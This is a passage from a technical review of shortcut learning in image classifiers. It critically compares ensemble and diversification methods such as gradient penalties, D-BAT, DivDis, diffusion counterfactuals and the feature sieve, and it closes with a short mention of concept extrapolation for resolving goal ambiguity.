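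The evidence that photographs have this structure is less direct. In one experiment, researchers trained new networks on the feature maps of a fixed middle layer, then repeated the training with only an eighth of the maps. In one architecture, single networks' accuracy fell from 76.1 to 70.8 per cent, while the ensemble's fell only from 80.3 to 78.8. Many images evidently contain more than one feature sufficient to classify them. The experiment does not show whether these features are shapes, textures or colours.

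### Common and rare features

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) examined how features are distributed over 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They defined a feature as one of the main directions in which a network's last activations vary. They treated directions in two networks as the same feature if the directions' values were strongly correlated across the test images. They counted an image as containing a feature if the feature's value for that image exceeded a threshold.

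Most features appeared in few images, but a few appeared in very many. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features also tended to share mistakes.

This contradicts part of the theory of views. According to that theory, the images with the most features should be the easiest, since any network will know at least one. Jiang and colleagues found that the images which most networks classified correctly tended to have fewer features, and that difficult images had many rare ones. They propose a model with common and rare features. If a class has $t$ features of one kind, a network has learned $c$ of them and an image contains $n$, the probability that the network knows none of the image's features is

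$$\binom{t-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{t}{n}$$

With the simulation's default values, a network has learned 7 of 20 common features and an image contains 5 of the 20, so the chance that the network has learned none of the features in the image is 8 per cent. For rare features, a network has learned 3 of 180 and an image contains 10, which raises the chance to 84 per cent. Most networks therefore give the same answer on images with common features. An ensemble has more to gain on images with only rare features, where one network may have learned a feature that the rest have missed.

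The study measured how common each feature is, not how hard it is to extract. Its method can also miss hard features, which Lampinen and colleagues showed often account for little of the variation in a network's activations. Each network was also trained on a different random selection of 45,000 images, so some of the differences between networks may come from the data rather than the random initial weights.

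### What a random start can change

These results are compatible if the random start determines which of several about equally easy and common features a network learns, but rarely makes it learn a hard feature instead of an easy one. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the features are about equal in this way. They call them "symmetric" and say this is why the random start determines which ones a network learns. Wheels and headlights, for example, are both local shapes of similar complexity. The theory does not predict whether a network will learn fur or the outline of a whole animal.

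The two slab datasets test this reading most directly, and they support it, because the ensemble helped only where the features were equally complex. The two datasets also differ in noise, but the collages gave the same result with four cues that all matched the training labels perfectly. In the tests by Scimeca and colleagues, networks trained from ten random starts likewise all relied on colour.

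There is less evidence for photographs. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that accurate networks trained with labels tend to make similar predictions. Ritter and colleagues trained copies of Inception that differed in how often they chose shape over colour, so random initialisation can shift the balance between cues. But the differences were too small for some copies to rely on shape alone and others on colour alone. None of these studies removed shape and texture in turn from the images given to each member of an ImageNet ensemble, which would be a better test.

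### Networks restricted to different cues

If different random starts do not lead some networks to use easy cues and others hard ones, a developer can design the networks to do so. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, trained some networks on edge images and gave others the small receptive fields of a BagNet. They used only 100 labelled images per class from CIFAR-10 and from STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images.

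They then measured how strongly two networks' correct answers were correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that both were right on exactly the same images.

| Pair of networks | CIFAR-10, correlation | CIFAR-10, ensemble accuracy (%) | STL-10, correlation | STL-10, ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary + ordinary | 0.60 | 54.0 | 0.55 | 57.1 |
| Edge + edge | 0.59 | 54.7 | 0.52 | 58.2 |
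| Small-patch + small-patch | 0.66 | 43.5 | 0.49 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary + edge | 0.26 | 58.2 | 0.31 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary + small-patch | 0.38 | 53.0 | 0.36 | 57.2 |
| Edge + small-patch | 0.17 | 55.1 | 0.21 | 61.4 |

Two networks of the same kind overlapped far more than an edge network and a small-patch network did. The edge and small-patch networks, the least similar pair, made the best ensemble on STL-10. They did not on CIFAR-10, because the small-patch network was only 42 per cent accurate on its own, about 10 points below the other two.

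The networks gained more when they learned from each other. In co-training, each network labels unlabelled images, and both then train on the labels that either network is most confident in. The researchers repeated this with more of the images each time, then trained a new ordinary network on the resulting labels. On CIFAR-10, this final network reached 74.3 per cent accuracy when the labels came from an edge network and a small-patch network, and 65.1 per cent when they came from two ordinary networks. On STL-10, the figures were 67.3 and 61.2 per cent.

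The small-patch network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42 to 74 per cent, overtaking its partner's. Local cues were therefore enough to classify most of these images, and the network's small receptive field had not been the main obstacle. The 100 labelled examples per class had been too few for it to learn those cues.

Jain and colleagues also tested misleading cues in the labelled images. In one experiment, they tinted the labelled STL-10 photographs according to class. In another, networks had to tell men from women in photographs of faces, and in the labelled set all the women were blond and none of the men were. Neither pattern held in the unlabelled or test images.

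| Accuracy (%) | Labelled images only | With its own added labels | With exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted photographs, ordinary network | 14.0 | 17.6 | – |
| Tinted photographs, edge network | 56.0 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Tinted photographs, small-patch network | 13.1 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Faces, ordinary network | 67.1 | 71.6 | – |
| Faces, edge network | 80.9 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Faces, small-patch network | 69.4 | 64.9 | 91.4 |

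Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on the tinted photographs and 50 per cent on the faces. The ordinary and small-patch networks classified almost entirely by tint, and a network trained on its own labels mostly repeated its mistake. Averaging the outputs of different kinds of network did not help either, because the networks that relied on colour lowered the ensemble's accuracy. Exchanging labels did help, because the edge network's labels contradicted the tint and the small-patch network had to learn a different feature.

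On the tinted photographs, though, only the edge network's labels helped. A new network trained on the exchanged labels reached 57.9 per cent, and one trained on the edge network's labels alone reached 57.8. On the faces, the corresponding figures were 92.0 and 86.6 per cent, so the small-patch network added information that the edge images lacked.

This success depended on the researchers knowing that the misleading cue was a colour and using edge images, which mostly remove it, and on their having unlabelled images in which the cue did not hold. The edge networks are also weak evidence about global shape, because edge images keep local shape too.

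### Joining features for a new task

An ensemble that averages outputs can use a feature only through the answers its members give. Alternatively, the last hidden activations of all the members can be joined into one long vector, and a new linear classifier trained on it. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, did this with networks that differed only in their random seeds. Joining the activations helped only a little on the original task, but much more when the task or the data changed.

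*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) reports figures for networks trained on ImageNet. It also includes a new comparison in which several briefly trained networks received no more training in total than one network trained for longer. The iNaturalist dataset in the table contains photographs of plant and animal species.

| Accuracy of a new linear classifier (%) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
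|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One wider network, as large as four ResNet-50s | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Four ResNet-50s joined | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| *Limited total training:* | | | |
| One ResNet-50, 450,000 steps | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| Four joined, 100,000 steps each | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| Five joined, 80,000 steps each | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

On ImageNet, the joined networks were hardly better than a single network, and slightly worse when total training was limited, but they were 5 to 12 points better on the new tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that each network keeps only the features needed to reduce its training error, and that different networks keep different features. This agrees with the theory of views, since a second feature that adds little on ImageNet may separate two species of bird.

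Part of the advantage may have other causes. Four joined ResNet-50s give the linear classifier 8,192 numbers per image instead of 2,048, which helps even if the features are similar. In the comparison with limited training, the joined networks also trained for fewer steps, and features may transfer better before a network has fully specialised in ImageNet. Evaluating a single network stopped after 100,000 steps would have tested this, but the reported results do not include this comparison.

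These experiments also do not measure whether the additional features are harder. Yunis's thesis provides some indirect evidence that they need not be. It confirms that joined networks trained from different random starts do much better on new data than one larger network. It also tests joined networks trained with the strongest directions in their weights blocked, the method that led networks to use the neglected photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. These did not appear to do better than joined networks that differed only in their random starts.

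## Can training against the easy cue bring out harder ones?

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same easy cue. A more direct way to find other cues is to train further networks on the same labels while penalising them for working like the first. For example, in collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, a second network that avoids the digit can still fit the labels by using the vehicle. Teney and colleagues expect such a penalty to favour harder cues in general, because if ordinary training finds the simplest solution, as it did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, any different solution should be more complex. But a network can also differ from the first in trivial ways, such as using other pixels of the same digit, so the outcome depends on how the penalty measures difference.

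### Penalising shared gradients

Teney and colleagues compare networks by their input gradients. An input gradient is a list with one number for each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. Each number gives the change in the score of the network's top class if that value rises slightly. A network that relies on the digit has large numbers where the digit is and small ones elsewhere. The researchers train many networks $g_1, g_2, \dots$ at the same time and minimise

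$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second part, $h_k$ is the input for training example $k$, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second penalty.

Suppose an input has only four values, two from the digit and two from the vehicle. Two networks that use the digit might have the gradients (3, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0), which gives a penalty of 8. If the second network used the vehicle instead, its gradient might be (0, 0, 2, 2) and the penalty would be 0. But the penalty would also be 0 if the second network used only the digit and had the gradient (1, −3, 0, 0). Aligned gradients therefore suggest that two networks share a feature, but networks can also share a feature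 when their gradients aren't aligned.

All the networks learn to label the training images correctly, but their gradients also affect their answers on unfamiliar images. As an image departs from the training images, each network's output changes according to its gradient, so networks with different gradients come to give different answers.

The researchers tested the penalty on their four-block collages, where ordinary networks had all relied on the MNIST digit. The table shows the accuracy of whichever network did best on each test set.

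| Best network when only this block is informative (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 networks | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 networks | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

With the penalty, the networks learned all four cues between them, though each network was typically good at only one. Learning the hardest cue still took a large collection of networks. Even with 96, the best one reached 61.7 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 68.7 per cent for a network that had no other cue to learn from. The penalty did not remove the preference for easy cues, since in large collections more networks used the digit or the clothing than the other two blocks.

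The other two tests use more natural images. In both, Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers on the output of a shared, pretrained ResNet. In the first test, the classifiers have to identify the activity in a photograph, such as climbing. Each activity has a typical background in the training images, such as rock, and a different one in the test images, such as ice. The second test, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The classifiers are trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

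| Accuracy (%) | Average network | Ensemble | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, independent training | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Activities, output penalty | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Activities, gradient penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, independent training | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

The PACS figures are averages over the four styles. The gradient penalty raised the best network's accuracy by about 2 points on activities and 1 point on PACS. The average network also improved. This is surprising, because greater variety could just as well produce more bad networks. Teney and colleagues think complex cues happen to work better for these activities, and they warn against expecting the same elsewhere. On activities, the penalty on large outputs, which was designed to counter gradient starvation, did almost as well, so most of the gain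 there does not depend on making the networks different.

The researchers picked the best network by its accuracy on the test images, which would be impossible in real use. To check that they had not just picked a lucky network, they tested the networks that did best on PACS paintings on detecting horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100, the network trained with the gradient penalty scored 79.7 and the independently trained one scored 74.6.

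The method also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) roughly reproduced the collage results with 16 networks, but the method failed when they widened the collages from 16 to 32 pixels. The best networks then recognised only the digit, likely because gradients can differ within the digit in more ways when the image is larger. The method also failed when the networks shared their early layers and had to learn those layers from the collages.

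### Disagreeing on unlabelled images

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compare the networks' answers instead of their gradients. Their method, D-BAT, needs a second set of unlabelled images in which the cues do not always go together. They train the first network in the ordinary way, then train the second to label the training images correctly and to give different answers from the first on the unlabelled ones.

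For two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two networks give class 1 for an unlabelled image. The second network's loss then includes the term

$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The expression in the large brackets is the probability of getting two different answers if each network draws a class at random according to its own probabilities. If both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.9, this is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and $A$ is about 1.71. If the second network gives class 1 a probability of only 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and $A$ falls to about 0.20. The second network can therefore reduce its loss by reversing the first network's answer.

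Suppose that all training images in class 1 show red circles, all those in class 0 show green squares, and the first network uses only colour. The unlabelled images include red squares and green circles. The first network puts the red squares in class 1 and the green circles in class 0, so the second network, which is trained to disagree with it on these images, has to do the reverse. A network that uses only shape gives these answers. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this result for two cues with two values each. With so few combinations, only one rule fits the labels and disagrees wherever it should, but real images may allow many such rules.

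They tested D-BAT with pairs of networks and used labelled validation images to choose the better network of each pair. The unlabelled images came either from the same source as the test images or from a different one.

| Accuracy of the better network (%) | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit paired with clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
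| Digit paired with vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Birds on land or water | 86.0 | 88.7 | – |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

In the first two tests the digit no longer predicts the label, so a network that uses the digit is right about half the time. The other unlabelled images in these tests, which paired digits with classes outside the task (such as frogs instead of cars and trucks), were nearly as useful as test-like images for clothing but much less useful for vehicles. On coloured digits, where each digit had its own colour in training, accuracy with random colours rose from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent. But with 65 kinds of household object, the better network showed no clear gain (50.4 to 51.1 per cent).

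The researchers tried six values of $\alpha$ on the tumour images, which came from a hospital absent from the labelled training data. The smallest value, one millionth, worked best. Such a weak penalty seems unlikely to explain the whole 13-point gain. The network also processed unlabelled images from the new hospital during training, and its normalisation layers may have adapted to them. A network that processed these images without the disagreement term would be a better comparison than the ordinary network.

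Averaging the two D-BAT networks gave 91.9 per cent on tumours and 87.5 per cent on birds, slightly less than the better network alone. So once one network has learned a new cue, using that network alone can work better than combining the two.

D-BAT can also introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can keep using the digit on the training images and reverse its predictions on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found that large networks needed a smaller $\alpha$, probably because they can learn to do this more easily.

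### Independent answers from one network

Lee and colleagues developed a related method, DivDis, in which one network has several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Every head learns to predict the training labels. On the unlabelled images, the loss pushes the heads' predictions to be statistically independent rather than opposite.

The reason is that two heads can disagree on every unlabelled image and still use the same feature, if one of them always reverses the other's answer. DivDis therefore penalises the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

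$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$, while $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. Suppose the first head predicts 1, 1, 0, 0 for four images. If the second predicts 0, 0, 1, 1, each prediction determines the other, and $I$ is about 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. If the second predicts 1, 0, 1, 0, knowing the first head's prediction doesn't help to guess the second's, and $I$ is 0.

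Pagliardini and colleagues object that this measure can reject the right solution. In their example, the two cues conflict in every unlabelled case, so two heads that use different cues always disagree and their mutual information is at its maximum. The objection is correct for those data, but in Lee and colleagues' example the unlabelled data contain all combinations of the cues equally often, so heads that use different cues are independent. Such data are instead a problem for D-BAT, because it also rewards the second network for contradicting the first where both cues indicate the same class, and only the training labels counteract this. Which measure works better therefore depends on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled images.

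DivDis did well when the easy cue predicted every training label. In one test, Lee and colleagues used the photographs of birds on land or water but removed every training image that showed a water bird on land or a land bird on water. They then measured each network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary network scored 7.0 per cent, two independently trained networks 34.8 and the researchers' version of the gradient penalty 33.4. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent after the researchers used 16 labelled images to choose between its two heads.

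The results were weaker for harder cues and less artificial problems. On the four-block collages, DivDis with four heads reached 75.1 per cent for the house number and 66.1 for the clothing, but only 53.4 for the CIFAR-10 photograph, the hardest cue, which it barely learned. These results hardly changed with larger collages, so DivDis is less affected by image size than the gradient penalty is.

Another test used chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many already had a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one only from 71.7 to 73.7 per cent. In a test of classifying hair colour, DivDis was 55.0 per cent accurate on the group it classified least accurately. A method that gives extra weight to images the first network misclassifies reached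 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6 per cent when they tuned it without them.

### Generating the missing combinations

Unlabelled images in which the cues vary separately may be hard to find. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generated them with a diffusion model. They trained the model on pictures of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together. The model still produced some new combinations, such as a square in a colour that only another shape had in training.

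They then trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on the original pictures, with an added term that rewarded them for disagreeing on the generated ones. Without this term, all 100 relied on colour. They tried five versions of the term, including the one from DivDis, and also used real pictures with mixed cues for comparison. They repeated the experiment in a fuller paper, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023). The ranges in the table cover the five versions.

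| Pictures used for disagreement | Networks that left colour, of 100 | Networks that turned to shape, of 100 | Accuracy on pictures like the training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, generated | 6–25 | 0–5 | 62–90 |
| First paper, real | 9–33 | 0–14 | 58–79 |
| Second paper, generated | 4–11 | 0–2 | 76–92 |
| Second paper, real | 1–16 | 0–2 | 73–87 |

In every case, at least two thirds of the networks kept using colour. Most of those that stopped used size instead, which earlier experiments had found to be the next easiest cue. Training against colour also made the networks much less accurate. Ordinary networks classified pictures like the training set with 100 per cent accuracy, while in the first paper, the version that moved the most networks away from colour with generated pictures also had the lowest accuracy, 62 per cent.

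The researchers counted a network as using size if it did better on the size test than on the tests for the other cues. A network could meet this standard while scoring barely above chance, so some networks may have become worse at using colour without getting much better at anything else. The second paper gives some evidence against this, because average accuracy on the previously neglected cues rose by about 3 to 8 per cent.

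The diffusion model's training also has to stop partway, when its pictures are most useful. Early in training it produces many new combinations but draws them poorly. Later its pictures are almost perfect, but they mostly repeat combinations from the training set.

### At the scale of ImageNet

Most of these experiments involve a few classes and an obvious easy cue. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tested D-BAT and DivDis on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted how many different classes an ensemble of five vision transformers predicted for each image. On slightly corrupted photographs, the average was 1.09 for networks that differed only in their random starts and 1.04 for both D-BAT and DivDis, so neither method made the predictions more varied than random starts did.

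The researchers developed a version of D-BAT for large datasets that does without unlabelled images. Its networks disagree on the training images that the ensemble finds difficult. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ the average loss in the current batch, the disagreement term for that image has the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}$$

Early in training, when the average loss might be 4, an image with a loss of 8 gets a weight of 0.5. Later, when the average is 1, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 2. Both losses are twice the average, but the second image gets four times the weight, so the networks first learn the labels and then begin to disagree. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of networks per batch.

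With this method, the five networks named 5.00 different classes for slightly corrupted photographs, the maximum possible. But the researchers had chosen these settings to detect corrupted images, and the networks also named 5.00 classes for ordinary ImageNet photographs. If five networks always give five different answers, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent. This much disagreement may help flag unusual images, but it does not show that the networks have learned five useful cues.

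Results were better on a separate recognition test, ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because networks trained on ImageNet misclassify them. A single network classified 37.9 per cent of them correctly. An ensemble of five networks scored 37.8 per cent when trained with D-BAT and 36.3 per cent when trained with DivDis. The new method reached 43.0 per cent with five networks and 50.6 per cent with fifty, compared with 38.8 per cent for fifty independently trained networks. The gain is substantial, but the researchers did not test whether the networks had begun to use different cues, such as shape.

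They also trained only the last two layers of each network, on top of a shared, frozen transformer. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise the gradient penalty for a similar reliance on pretrained features. If simplicity bias has made the pretrained layers discard a cue, no penalty on later layers can recover it. Pretrained layers don't always discard such cues, since a good deal of shape information can still be decoded from the late layers of ordinary networks. Teney and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty can separate features but not regions of the image, because their small classifiers receive only the ResNet's averaged feature maps.

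### Erasing the easy feature

In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) observe that easy features are available in early layers and then spread through the rest of the network. Their method, the feature sieve, is meant to remove these features early so that later layers have to use others. It trains the early layers of a single network and doesn't need a second network for comparison.

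It attaches a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's intermediate layers. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's activations, while the main network trains as usual. In the second, the auxiliary network stays fixed, and the layers below it change until it can no longer tell the classes apart. If it gives class $c$ a probability of $q_c$ and there are $n$ classes, this second step minimises

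$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\ln q_c$$

For two classes, the loss is 2.31 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. Once one feature has been weakened, the auxiliary network has to find another predictive feature, which the next round weakens in turn. Attaching the auxiliary network to a later layer, or making it larger, allows the sieve to remove more complex features.

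On red and green digits, where both colour and shape predicted the label, an ordinary network was 57.0 per cent accurate once the colours were random. The feature sieve raised this to 99.5 per cent. In the same test on the digit-and-vehicle collages, the sieve raised accuracy only from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent, and the result varied by several points between runs. Removing an easy feature is evidently not enough to make a network learn a much harder one well. The sieve did make the vehicle easier to decode from the upper layers. In an ordinary network, the vehicle was partly decodable in early layers but less so in later ones.

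Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings for these tests using validation images in which the unwanted cue was random. When they randomised the digit's shape in those images instead of its colour, the same method produced a network that relied on colour. The sieve can therefore shift a network towards either cue, and in these tests the validation images determined which one.

On the photographs of activities, the sieve reached 72.1 per cent accuracy with test-like validation images and 65.8 per cent with validation images from the training set. Tiwari and Shenoy compare these results with 51.9 and 35.3 per cent for ordinary training. But Teney and colleagues' carefully tuned ordinary classifiers averaged 62.0 per cent on the same test, though they used a ResNet-50, which is larger than Tiwari and Shenoy's ResNet-18. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from better tuning or pretraining.

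The sieve also raised accuracy from 90.8 to 97.8 per cent on ordinary photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, and from 24.9 to 40.0 per cent on the more difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. However, the network started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, so it may already have had many of the features it needed. Tiwari and Shenoy present the result as greater resistance to texture bias, but they did not measure the network's use of shape.

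### Choosing between the cues

A harder cue is not necessarily better. Pagliardini and colleagues write that complex features are preferable only if they also explain data outside the training set.

Networks trained to differ from one another may also divide the cues in unhelpful ways. Teney and colleagues first trained their networks one after another, each to differ from those before it. On the collages, each new network used another pixel of the digit and none moved to a different block, so they trained all the networks together instead. They also warn that networks in a small collection may mix good and bad cues, and that a large collection may split a good solution into fragments. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer to train networks in sequence because training them together can lose the simplest solution, which may be the right one.

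Even if one network has learned the right cue, we cannot identify that network from the training data. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs in which every bird appears against a blue sky. The same images and labels could train a bird detector or a sky detector. Holding out some of these photographs for validation does not help, because both detectors do well on them. The sky detector may even do better, since a blue background can be easier to recognise than a bird's outline.

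The choice therefore requires outside information. With a few labelled photographs of birds on the ground, a developer could compare the networks. Someone who knows the task could also inspect which parts of an image each network relies on. DivDis needs few labels because it uses them on the images where the heads differ most. On the digit-and-vehicle collages, one label was enough to choose between two heads. On the bird photographs without mismatched backgrounds, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that retrained a network with 128 labels. Choosing among dozens of similar networks would generally take more labels than choosing between two very different heads.

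Concept extrapolation, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, applies the same idea to AI systems whose training leaves their goal ambiguous. The system keeps several hypotheses about what it was meant to learn that all fit its training examples. It then looks for new situations where they give different answers, and asks a person or acts cautiously. A system trained on the chest X-rays could consider both "collapsed lung" and "chest drain" as meanings of the label. These would give different answers for a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain, and a doctor's answer would show which was intended. This works only if the intended meaning is among the hypotheses and the system encounters a case that distinguishes it from the others.
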